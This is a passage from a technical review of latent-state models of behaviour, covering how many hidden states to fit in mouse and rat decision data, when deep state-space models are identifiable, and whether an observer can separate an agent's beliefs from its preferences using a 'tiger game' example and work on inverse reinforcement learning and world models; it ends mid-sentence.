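Researchers usually choose the number of states by fitting several models and comparing them on held-out data. This protects against overfitting but rarely gives a clear answer.

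| Study | Subjects | States used | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 37 mice | 3 | slightly better fit with four and five |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 37 mice | 4 | slightly better fit with five |
| Hulsey and colleagues | 13 mice | 3 to 5, chosen for each mouse | – |
| Senne and colleagues | 18 rats | 4 | small further gains |
| Nicoletti and Celani | 3 rats | 4 and 5 | almost no gain beyond five |
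| Nicoletti and Celani | mice choosing between two ports | 4 | little gain, and eventually some states go unused |

In three of these papers, the researchers report that they stopped adding states early, partly to keep the states interpretable. That is reasonable, but it means the number of states is partly their choice. When Ashwood and colleagues added a fourth state, it mostly split the engaged state into two with slightly different biases, much like the two engaged states that Mohammadi and colleagues found. Engaged behaviour may vary continuously, in which case whether a mouse has one engaged state or two depends on how researchers divide it.

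The animal may not have discrete states. A bias that drifts smoothly from left to right and back would also produce long runs of similar errors, and a hidden Markov model would divide the drift into steps. Adding states would make the steps finer, so the fit would keep improving slightly, as it does in several rows of the table. The models usually assign nearly all the probability to one state, but this is not evidence that the states are discrete, because the models cannot represent a position in between.

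Ashwood and colleagues tested this possibility against PsyTrack, a model in which the regression weights change a little on every trial. The three-state model predicted choices better than PsyTrack in all 37 mice, and a four-state version did so in all 15 mice from another experiment. They also showed that the method does not find lasting states where there are none. When they simulated animals with independent lapses, the classic lapse model fitted best every time.

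Simulated choices from the three-state model resembled the mice's real choices more closely than those from the lapse models did. The mice made 6,111 runs of more than five identical choices. Of 100 simulations of the three-state model, 15 produced at least that many, while no simulation of the lapse models did. The three-state model still tended to produce too few long runs. In the example mouse, periods of engagement also sometimes lasted a whole session, and their durations didn't follow the distribution that a Markov chain implies.

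These tests count against pure drift, but not against a mixture of drift and switching. Hulsey and colleagues found that most changes were abrupt but some were gradual, and that in about 13 per cent of trials no state had a probability above 0.8. Their pupil measurements don't settle the question either, because arousal varies continuously and a model that divided it into a few levels would show the same relationship with pupil size.

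To check whether another model would find the same states, Senne and colleagues also fitted an ordinary GLM-HMM, which uses choices but not reaction times, to the same rats. The two models' states agreed more than chance would predict in every rat, and they followed similar daily patterns in the two rats examined closely. The GLM-HMM's states lasted longer, probably because reaction times reveal changes that choices alone do not. Agreement above chance is a low standard, and because both models assume discrete states, the comparison supports the timing of the changes more than their discreteness.

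### What deeper models have added

Few of these models are deep, and none of the main results above depends on a deep state-space model with a random latent state. In simple choice tasks, such a model may have little to add, since networks with one to four units already predict animals' choices as well as larger ones do. Even for people, Ji-An and colleagues got about the same accuracy with 5 to 20 units as with 50. Their large network mainly served to share information between subjects.

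Deep models are more useful when behaviour is richer than a choice between two ports. The fruit flies studied by Teng and colleagues, for example, receive visual input far too detailed for a table of transition probabilities. But small models, whose states researchers can name and whose posteriors they can compute exactly, have so far had more convincing external checks.

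## When do the data determine the latent state?

Two very different latent states can predict behaviour equally well. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, possibly except for a stated ambiguity such as which state gets which name. Without further assumptions, the latent state of a deep state-space model is not identifiable.

### One model in many coordinates

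Take a fitted model and any smooth invertible map $h$, and let the new latent state be $\hat z_t = h(z_t)$. The transition and emission can absorb the change:

$$\hat p(\hat z_t \mid \hat z_{t-1}) = p\big(h^{-1}(\hat z_t) \mid h^{-1}(\hat z_{t-1})\big)\,\big|\det J_{h^{-1}}(\hat z_t)\big|, \qquad \hat p(y_t \mid \hat z_t) = p\big(y_t \mid h^{-1}(\hat z_t)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives, and its determinant corrects for how much the map stretches the space. If the initial distribution changes in the same way, substituting $\hat z_t = h(z_t)$ into the likelihood integral gives back the old integral. Both models therefore assign the same probability to every data set. The ELBO doesn't distinguish them either, because an invertible map leaves KL divergences unchanged. Only restrictions the modeller places on the networks, such as a separate variance for each component,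 can favour one version.

In the linear-Gaussian model, an invertible matrix $T$ changes $A$ to $TAT^{-1}$, $C$ to $CT^{-1}$ and the transition noise's covariance $Q$ to $TQT^\top$. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad T=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

give

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.4\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

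Without noise, the first model started at $(2, 1)$ produces 3, then $1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3$, then 1.87. The second model started at $(3, 1)$ also produces 3, then $0.9 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 1 = 2.3$, then 1.87. Someone using the first model would describe two memory traces that fade at different rates and never interact. Someone using the second would describe one trace as pushing the other down. Both models have the same decay rates, 0.9 and 0.5, because these are the eigenvalues of both matrices.

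The tiger agent's count and its belief also represent the same state. Each determines the other, so a model fits the data equally well whether its latent state holds the count or the belief. The data therefore don't determine the distances between states. Moving from a count of 0 to +1 changes the belief by 0.35, while moving from +1 to +2 changes it by only 0.12. The wildfire model's variables, which reversed when Chen and colleagues removed the anchor to the language model, are another example of this ambiguity.

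### Machines with different numbers of states

Two models can also behave identically even when no invertible map connects their latent states. Suppose the tiger counter had two versions of its zero node, one for a new game and one for a game in which the growls have cancelled out. The agent listens at both nodes and moves to +1 or −1 from either, so this six-node machine behaves like the five-node one.

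A standard procedure finds such redundant nodes in a deterministic machine. It first groups the nodes by action, which here puts −1, both zeros and +1 together because the agent listens at all of them. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups after the same observation. A left growl takes only +1 to "open right door", and a right growl takes only −1 to "open left door", so +1 and −1 leave the group. No later step separates the two zeros, so the procedure merges them. The result is the smallest machine with this behaviour, unique apart from the names of its nodes.

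If updates are random, a state is also redundant when its predictions are a weighted average of other states' predictions. For example, Nicoletti and Celani's data on rats could not distinguish a two-valued memory that switches at random from a graded memory, because each graded value makes the same predictions as a mixture of "left" and "right".

The smallest machine that reproduces an agent's behaviour contains only the information needed to produce that behaviour. The agent itself may store more, as the artificial agent that added up digits did.

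### Defining the state by its predictions

In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced predictive state representations, which avoid arbitrary coordinates by defining the state through observable events. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests. The list is sufficient if the prediction for every other test is a function of it. In a linear representation these functions are linear, and every POMDP with $k$ world states has such a representation with at most $k$ tests.

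The growls in the tiger problem need only the probability $q$ that the next growl comes from the left. The probability that the next two both do is $q - 0.1275$, so after one left growl the new value is

$$q' = \frac{q - 0.1275}{q}.$$

Starting from 0.5, this rule gives 0.745 and then 0.83, the same forecasts as before, without reference to a tiger. Adding the probability $r$ of a right growl as a second test makes the rule linear, because $q + r = 1$ and so $q - 0.1275 = 0.8725q - 0.1275r$.

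An onlooker can define the agent's state in the same way by reversing the roles. A test now consists of growls that the agent might hear and actions that it might take. When the agent is listening, its count is 2 minus the number of left growls in a row that would make it open the right-hand door. This fixes the meaning of the count, but only as a fact about the agent's behaviour.

### Switching between regimes

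A modeller has to restrict the model for the data to determine the latent state's coordinates more fully. One such restriction is to assume a switching dynamical system, in which a discrete regime selects one of several transition rules, a continuous latent state $z_t$ follows that rule, and a function $f$ maps $z_t$ to the data, with added noise.

Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, proved that unlimited data determine the distribution of the latent path up to relabelling the regimes and an affine map, $z \mapsto Mz + c$, under these conditions:

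- In each regime, the next latent state is Gaussian, and its mean and covariance are analytic functions of the previous one. (An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere.)
- No two regimes have the same mean and covariance functions, and the initial distributions are distinct Gaussians.
- The function $f$ is piecewise linear, and almost every output comes from only one latent state.
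- The modeller knows the distribution of the observation noise.

The first two conditions identify the regimes. Two different analytic functions can agree only on a set of zero volume, so swapping two regimes' rules in only part of the space would change the data. Roughly, a non-affine map of the space would make the Gaussian transitions non-Gaussian, so only affine maps remain possible.

An affine map can still mix the components, as in the linear example. Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, reduced the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting the components. They assume that the components' noises are independent within each regime and that, between some pair of regimes, each component's noise variance changes by a different factor. Suppose both components have a noise variance of 1 in one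 regime, and variances of 1 and 4 in another. Rotating the components by 45 degrees leaves the noise unchanged in the first regime, but in the second it gives both components a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of magnitude 1.5. This correlation violates the independence assumption, which rules out the rotation. If both variances had quadrupled, the rotated noises would have remained uncorrelated, and the rotation could not have been ruled out this way.

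The theorem also covers transitions that depend on several earlier steps, and it does not require the modeller to know the number of regimes. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) extends the argument about dependence on earlier steps to models whose variables also affect one another within the same step.

In the 2023 experiments, the true system had two latent dimensions and three regimes. When the data had 2 to 100 dimensions, the fitted models scored 0.996 to 0.998 for identifying the regimes, where 1 is perfect, and the error in the transition rules was between 0.005 and 0.031. When the data were small colour images, the regime score was still 0.988, but the error in the transition rules rose to 0.309. The paper attributes the larger error to the reconstruction term outweighing the KL term.

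The 2026 paper tested six kinds of simulated data. After the best affine adjustment, the inferred latent states matched the true ones almost perfectly in all six. A stricter comparison, which allowed only reordering and rescaling, gave a worse match when the noise was the same in every regime, as the theory predicts. The match was also worse in three more complicated settings that met the conditions. Identifiability is defined for unlimited data and perfect fitting, but these models were trained on 10,000 sequences by maximising the ELBO. Even with unlimited data, maximising the ELBO would not guarantee finding the true model, particularly if the inference network can output only Gaussians.

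### Noise with a known structure

Changes in the noise can also help without switching transition rules. Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems*, consider a model in which each component of the latent state has its own noise source:

$$z_{k,t} = f_k(z_{t-1}, s_{k,t}), \qquad x_t = g(z_t).$$

Their example is a drone on video. The latent state includes its position and speed, and the noise $s_t$ includes gusts of wind.

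The theorem assumes that $g$ never maps two latent states to the same data, and that the previous and current latent states together determine the noise. The noise sources must be independent of one another and of the previous latent state, given an auxiliary variable $u$. This variable may be a recorded condition, such as the weather, or the previous value of the noise. The noise distribution must also change with $u$ in enough different ways. With $K$ latent components, there must be $2K$ values of $u$ at which certain derivatives of the log-density form linearly independent vectors. This excludes Gaussian noise that has the same variance in every direction.

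Under these conditions, the data determine the latent components up to their order and a separate invertible map for each. For example, an observer would know that one component tracks height, but not whether its value is height or height cubed. Earlier work had shown this result for the latent states. Hızlı and colleagues extended it to the noise and the transition function, so the model can also forecast. In simulations, the method recovered the latent dynamics accurately and adapted quickly to new environments.

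### Intervening on the latent state

If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, as in most state-space models, passive data cannot rule out rotations. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, solve this with experiments that set parts of the latent state directly. Their model of a stimulated brain is

$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

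where $x_t$ is the latent state and $u_t$ the recorded stimulation. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for every component that the stimulation reaches and 1 for the others. A stimulated component therefore takes its value from the input and the noise, and its past no longer matters. This is a "hard" intervention.

Even without interventions, the data determine the latent state up to an affine map. Suppose two models fit equally well, and $\psi$ maps the latent states of one to those of the other. Their transition densities agree, apart from a factor that depends only on $x_t$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to both $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ removes this factor and leaves

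$$Q^{-1} J_g(x_{t-1}) = J_\psi(x_t)^\top\, \hat Q^{-1} J_{\hat g}\big(\psi(x_{t-1})\big)\, J_\psi(x_{t-1}).$$

The left side doesn't contain $x_t$, so $J_\psi(x_t)$ on the right must be constant, which makes $\psi$ affine. The argument requires Gaussian transitions, a smooth transition function with an invertible derivative matrix at some point, and a smooth, one-to-one emission with a smooth inverse.

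Interventions then restrict the matrix $M$ of the affine map. If an intervention sets component $j$ in one model but does not set component $i$ in the other, the entry $M_{ij}$ must be zero. The matrix therefore splits into blocks of components that the interventions always set together. This step also requires that the latent state can take any value, with or without an intervention. If, for every pair of components, some intervention sets exactly one of the two, the latent state is determined up to order, scale and shift. For three components, two interventions are enough if one sets the first component and the other sets the first and second.

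Tolle and colleagues simulated three accounts of decision-making that can produce indistinguishable activity. In one, the state decays to a resting point; in another, it adds up the input; and in the third, it settles at one of two stable points. With interventional data, their nonlinear model recovered the qualitative dynamics of all three. A linear model merged the two stable points into one.

In the two-well system, accuracy in recovering the latent path rose from near chance to near its maximum as the number of interventions increased from none to about 600. The model reconstructed the data almost perfectly throughout, so the accuracy of forecasts made without further data was a much better indicator than reconstruction of whether the latent state was right.

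The recordings from a macaque and a person with epilepsy can test only the model's predictions, since the true latent state is unknown. For stimulation at a site left out of training, the nonlinear model's forecasts of the person's brain activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. That site was only 3.5 mm from one used in training, and the theory does not cover predictions for sites left out of training.

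### Do the conditions hold for recorded behaviour?

In the onlooker's problem, the latent state is the agent's memory and the data are actions. The tiger counter fails most of the conditions.

| Condition | Theorems that need it | The tiger counter |
|---|---|---|
| Different latent states give different noiseless data | all three, though the switching theorem allows rare exceptions | fails, since the agent listens at −1, 0 and +1 |
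| Random noise in every latent component | all three | fails, since the growls determine the count |
| A variable that changes the noise in many ways | structured noise | none, since there is no noise |
| Separate interventions on latent components | interventional | fails, since nobody sets the count |

More varied behaviour would help with the first condition. With two possible actions, the policy maps memory to a single number, the probability of one of them. No smooth function can map two or more dimensions of memory to one number without giving some different memory states the same probability. The nine movement variables that Teng and colleagues recorded for each fly could distinguish states in more dimensions.

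Discrete actions cause a further difficulty. Tolle and colleagues' proof first recovers the distribution of the noiseless signal from the noisy data, which is possible for Gaussian noise or counts of nerve impulses. For a choice between left and right, the noiseless signal is the probability of going right. An animal whose probability is always 0.5 goes right as often as one whose probability is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so single choices can't distinguish them. Longer sequences may, but this theorem doesn't show when.

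An experimenter could reset the agent's memory by restarting the game at random times. A reset is close to a hard intervention, but it affects the whole memory at once, so it doesn't separate any pair of components. Playing extra growls changes the count without erasing its previous value, so it isn't a hard intervention. For animals with noisy memories, time of day might serve as the auxiliary variable. It would have to affect only the noise, but tiredness probably also changes how an animal updates its memory.

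These theorems give sufficient conditions, so a model that fails them may still be identifiable. As Balsells-Rodas and colleagues note in the 2026 paper, hidden Markov models with finitely many states are identifiable under mild conditions. Proofs for those models rely on data from different steps being independent once the states are known. The models of engaged and biased mice therefore have a stronger case for identifiability than an RSSM, especially because each state specifies choices for many stimulus strengths. But the guarantee assumes that the animal has discrete states, and choosing how many to fit is a separate practical question.

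### Recovering a latent state from four steps

In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) proved a result that seems to suit behavioural data better, because it doesn't require interventions or a particular form for the transition. Their recordings contain states and actions, written together as $x_t$. An unrecorded context $c_t$, such as wind, affects how the surroundings respond and may affect the agent's actions. Given unlimited recordings, the joint distribution of four consecutive steps determines the posterior $p(c_t \mid x_{t-2}, x_{t-1}, x_t, x_{t+1})$ up to an invertible map of $c_t$.

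The theorem has three assumptions. The recorded data and the context together have the Markov property. Several conditional distributions must also lose no information, so that, for example, two different distributions over contexts always lead to different distributions over the next step. Finally, for any two contexts there must be recorded values at which the following ratio differs:

$$k(c_t) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, c_t)\; p(\bar x_t \mid \bar x_{t-1}, c_t)}{p(\bar x_t \mid x_{t-1}, c_t)\; p(x_t \mid \bar x_{t-1}, c_t)}.$$

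The bars mark alternative values at the same steps, so $k$ measures how strongly the context links one step to the next. If all variables are discrete, the proof combines four-step probabilities into a matrix whose eigenvalues are the values of $k$ and whose eigenvectors are the distributions $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, c_t)$. Distinct eigenvalues determine the eigenvectors, but not which context value each one belongs to. The theorem therefore rules out a latent state that holds more or less information than the true context, but doesn't constrain its coordinates at all. Feng and colleagues point out that this is enough for control, since a policy can learn to undo the map from the true context to the latent state.

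One test of the method used a simulated running robot in changing wind. A linear readout recovered the wind less accurately when the model had no access to later observations, as the theorem would suggest. The readout's error was 0.12 with the true future observations, 0.18 with predicted ones, and 0.28 without the step that uses those predictions to refine the estimate. In practice, blocks of 6 to 20 steps worked better than the theoretical minimum of four.

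The theorem does not apply to the tiger agent's memory. The proof assumes that once $x_{t-1}$ and $c_t$ are known, the previous context gives no further information about $x_t$. This assumption is reasonable for wind, which changes regardless of what the agent observes. But if the agent's count is now 0, a previous count of −1 means the latest growl came from the left, and a previous count of +1 means it came from the right.

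Leaving the growls out of $x_t$ restores this step but breaks another assumption, because the current action then depends only on the current count. The probabilities in $k$ therefore cancel, and the ratio is 1 for every count. Pairing each action with the growl that follows it has the same effect. The next step also can't distinguish every distribution over five counts, because there are only three actions.

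### What every equivalent model shares

Models that no data set can distinguish make the same predictions. They also group histories in the same way, where two histories belong together if the model gives the same probabilities for all later actions whatever the agent observes next. Applying an invertible map to the latent state doesn't change this grouping, and neither does splitting or merging redundant states.

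The histories an agent treats alike can reveal a lot about its memory. The tiger counter treats the sequence right, left, left like a single left and keeps the doors closed, while the agent that remembers only its last two steps treats it like left, left and opens a door. With enough recordings, an onlooker can therefore tell which information each agent uses without knowing how either agent stores it.

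Even here, the data determine the grouping only for histories that occur. They don't determine how to group histories with a lead of three, for example, because the tiger agent never reaches one. The grouping also doesn't include the probability of each history, so we cannot tell from it whether the agent waits for a second growl because it thinks its hearing is unreliable or because it strongly wants to avoid the tiger.

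## Can actions show what an agent believes as distinct from what it wants?

Suppose two agents play the tiger game by the same rule: open a door as soon as the expected gain is positive, and otherwise listen. Agent A believes it hears correctly with probability 0.85 and counts the tiger as nine times as bad as the prize is good. If $b$ is its belief that a door is safe, it expects to gain $b - 9(1-b)$ from opening that door, so it opens when $b$ exceeds 0.9. Agent B believes it hears correctly with probability 0.7 and counts the tiger as four times as bad, so it opens when its belief exceeds 0.8.

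| Lead in growls from one side | A's belief (opens above 0.90) | B's belief (opens above 0.80) | What both agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | listen |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | listen |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.84 | open the other door |

The agents act alike after every possible sequence of growls, so no recording of this task, however long, can tell them apart. A model fitted to either agent could reproduce the counter exactly, but its latent state would not show whether a count of two means 0.97 or 0.84. Unlike the relabelling of latent states, this problem would remain even if the onlooker could read the agent's count directly.

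Many other agents would fit the same recording. Let $o = p/(1-p)$ be the odds for a trust of $p$, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of how bad the tiger is to how good the prize is. The agent opens a door at the first lead $n$ for which $o^n > \rho$. If it waits for a lead of two, the onlooker learns only that $o \le \rho < o^2$. An agent that trusts its hearing at 0.6 fits if $\rho$ is between 1.5 and 2.25, and one that trusts it at 0.95 fits if $\rho$ is between 19 and 361.

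The difference matters once the agents' situation changes. Suppose someone convinces both agents that growls are right 85 per cent of the time. A behaves as before. B's belief after one growl rises to 0.85, which is above its threshold, so it no longer waits for a second growl. The fitted counter would predict no change in either agent.

### What a bigger prize would reveal

If the prize is five times larger, B expects to gain $0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0.5$ at even odds, so it opens a door without listening. A would expect to lose 2, so it listens once. It then expects to gain $0.85 \times 5 - 0.15 \times 9 = 2.9$ and opens a door.

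The onlooker could even measure how far each agent trusts its hearing by trying many prize sizes. With a prize $m$ times as good, the agent opens at the first lead $n$ for which $o^n > \rho/m$. It therefore begins to open after a single growl when $m$ passes $\rho/o$, and without listening when $m$ passes $\rho$. These points are 1.59 and 9 for A, and 1.71 and 4 for B. Dividing the second point by the first gives $o$, which is 5.67 for A and 2.33 for B. These odds correspond to probabilities of 0.85 and 0.7.

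This calculation assumes that five times the prize is worth five times as much to the agent. That may be wrong, since a hungry animal probably values its first drop of juice more than its fifth. A third agent could trust its hearing at 0.704, count the tiger as three times as bad as one prize is good, and value $m$ prizes at $\sqrt{m}$ times one prize. It would behave exactly like A at every prize size. The onlooker must also assume that a bigger prize doesn't change the agent's fear of the tiger or its trust in its hearing.

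Rewarding the agent with a chance of winning a prize would avoid the assumption about value, provided the agent believed the stated chances. If the experimenter raised the safe door's chance of giving the prize from one in ten to one in two, an agent that maximises expected value would treat the change as a fivefold increase, however much it valued the prize.

Economists face the same problem when they predict how people will respond to a new policy. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) distinguish reduced-form models, which only summarise behaviour, from structural models, which are designed to recover the preferences and beliefs behind it. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. A reduced-form model of past purchases is therefore of little use for predicting the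 effect of a lower tax, so economists instead estimated what buyers wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes.

### A reward to match any belief

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define how much it can recover. A behavioural model $f$ gives the policy that the agent would follow for each reward function. The model determines the reward up to a set $T$ of transformations if

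$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad R_2 = t(R_1)\ \text{for some } t \in T.$$

Even unlimited data would then narrow the reward down only to one such family. The behavioural model includes the environment's transition probabilities, so the definition measures how ambiguous the agent's wants remain once the onlooker has settled what the agent believes about how the world works.

A model that Rawat and Rust find in both economics and machine learning shows what happens when the onlooker has to infer both. The agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

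$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p$ is what the agent believes about the next state, $\beta$ is the discount factor, $V$ is the value of being in a state, and $\sigma$ sets how random the choices are. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \sigma\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \beta\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

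For any policy, any belief $p$ and any function $V$, this formula produces a reward that explains the policy perfectly. Setting $V$ to zero removes $p$ and leaves the reward $\sigma\log\pi$. An agent with this reward likes doing whatever it tends to do, and it would behave the same way whatever it believed.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers the case where the observer knows $p$. Even then, one agent's policy does not determine $V$. Observing a second agent with the same reward and environment but a different discount rate can remove this ambiguity, so that the reward is known up to a constant.

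An onlooker who knows the reward instead still cannot fully determine the belief. The formula gives one equation for each state and action, which constrains only the expected value of the next state. The belief is a distribution over next states, so the onlooker has to watch the agent pursue several known rewards to infer it.

A wrong assumption about an agent's preferences can also make the agent seem to have changed its beliefs. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym gives a reward of $-1$, exercising then gives $-16$, and the benefits afterwards give $30$. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+t)$. Before joining, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$. After joining, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so someone who didn't foresee this change of mind would join and then go home. An onlooker who assumed exponential discounting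 might conclude that the person had learned something discouraging about exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents who discount hyperbolically, IRL cannot recover enough of the reward to determine which policy would be best for them.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a more serious ambiguity. Observing optimal agents in every possible environment would resolve much of the uncertainty about their rewards. But observing more tasks may not help when agents make systematic mistakes, because different combinations of rewards and mistakes can explain the same behavior. The paper shows that without assumptions about how rational a person is, acting on the inferred reward can go almost arbitrarily wrong.

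The ambiguity is much smaller if the observer knows the agent's beliefs. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study a single choice between two actions when there are two possible world states, as when a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The best rule is to act when the probability of one state passes a threshold, which depends on how the doctor weighs the two kinds of error. The observer can find the threshold by noting the probability at which the decisions switch. The number of decisions needed for a precision of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/(p_c\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how often the probability falls near the threshold. Uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer because every threshold would produce the same decisions if the right answer were always obvious.

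In the tiger game, an agent's belief jumps from one value to the next, so even unlimited data would only place the threshold between two values. The method also assumes that the agent and the onlooker both know the true probabilities. If growls are right 85 per cent of the time, an onlooker who assumes B knows this will infer that B counts the tiger as between 5.7 and 32 times as bad as the prize is good, when B's actual ratio is 4.

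### When the prize is worth more in one state

Decision theorists have known a version of this problem since they first tried to derive probabilities from choices. In Leonard Savage's classical approach, an agent's choices between bets reveal its beliefs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that this works only if the observer assumes that a payoff is worth the same to the agent in every state.

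In the paper's example, a woman privately gives her sick husband a 10 per cent chance of recovering. Suppose money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. She can bet on his recovery, or take a lottery that pays the same sum with probability $\lambda$ whatever happens to him. The bet is worth $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ to her and the lottery $\lambda(0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1) = 1.2\lambda$, so she is indifferent at $\lambda = 0.25$. An onlooker who ignored that money is worth more to her if he recovers would conclude that she gave him a 25 per cent chance.

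*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states the general result for two states. Let $\mu$ be the agent's probability for state 1, and let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the values it places on payoffs in the two states. It ranks bets by $\mu u_1 + (1-\mu)u_0$. Any other probability $\tilde\mu$ between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking if the values change to

$$\tilde u_1 = \frac{\mu}{\tilde\mu}\,u_1, \qquad \tilde u_0 = \frac{1-\mu}{1-\tilde\mu}\,u_0.$$

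An agent's choices between bets reveal only the product of the probability it assigns to each state and the value it places on payoffs in that state. The choices don't show whether the agent values payoffs equally in both states, even if that is one possible explanation of them.

For example, a lopsided tiger agent opens the right-hand door once it has heard one more growl from the left than from the right, but opens the left-hand door only once it has heard three more from the right than from the left. It may have A's hearing and preferences but start each game 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. Or it may start at even odds but give 5.67 times as much weight to everything that happens when the tiger is on the left. No bet on the tiger's position can distinguish these explanations, whatever the stakes. If the prize's value is proportional to its size, varying the size would still reveal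 how much each growl shifts the agent's belief, but not the belief it started from. Similarly, a mouse in one of the biased states that Ashwood and colleagues found may expect the pattern on the left, or may just prefer turning the wheel that way.

*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) offers a way round the problem by adding a second event whose outcome doesn't matter to the agent once the state is known. For the woman in the example, this could be a laboratory result. Suppose her bets show that she expects a positive result with probability 0.8 if her husband will recover and 0.3 if he won't. If bets whose stakes matter equally to her whether or not he recovers show that she gives a positive result an overall probability of 0.35, she must give his recovery a probability of 0.1, since $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.35$. The method needs specially designed bets, which recordings of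 ordinary behaviour rarely contain.

### Setting the agent's goals

An observer can learn much more about what an agent believes by choosing the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its surroundings. The observer can therefore infer the model from the policy and the known goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goal from the policy and a model of the world.

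The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that stay fixed. The agent must observe the state directly and be able to reach every state from every other. It chooses each action deterministically from its goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then moving to another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

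The proof extracts one transition probability at a time by offering the agent a choice. To find the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the onlooker sets a goal that involves trying the transition many times. With its first move, the agent commits to one of two outcomes, either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A good agent commits to the likelier one. As $k$ rises from zero, the agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" near the median number of successes. Dividing the switching point, less one half, by the number of attempts gives the estimate $\hat P$. Richens and colleagues show that the policy determines an estimate with an error of at most

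$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A hundred attempts require a depth of 201. With $\delta = 0.1$, the error is then at most 0.053 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.01, as large as the probability, so a competent agent may know little about rare events. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition at great enough depth. This does not hold for an agent that cares only about its next step. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good for such an agent, whatever those effects were, so its choices would not show what probabilities it believed.

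The same kind of question would separate the two tiger agents. Each agent would commit to either "at most $k$" or "more than $k$" growls from the tiger's side, then listen 20 times, and the experimenter would reveal the tiger's location at the end. A switches at $k = 17$ and B at $k = 14$, which gives estimates of 0.825 and 0.675. How bad the tiger is doesn't matter because neither agent opens a door.

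But if growls are really right 85 per cent of the time, B is not a competent agent in the theorem's sense. At $k = 14$ it commits to an outcome with probability 0.07, while the alternative has probability 0.93. Richens and colleagues cover such cases with a variant in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. The variant assumes that the agent has such a model, whereas the main theorem derives this from the agent's competence.

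Their experiment used one randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. A simpler version of the procedure then queried the agents. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
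|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, yet the procedure still worked well for the better-trained agents. Deeper questions helped only up to a point. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, since the table compares the answers with the true probabilities and not with what the agents had learned. The agents also planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can recover a model that is known to exist, not whether agents trained without one learn one anyway.

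Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan or, in any deeper sense, knows it.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two outcomes always achieves at least half the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. With $n$ now standing for the number of attempts, the error is at most

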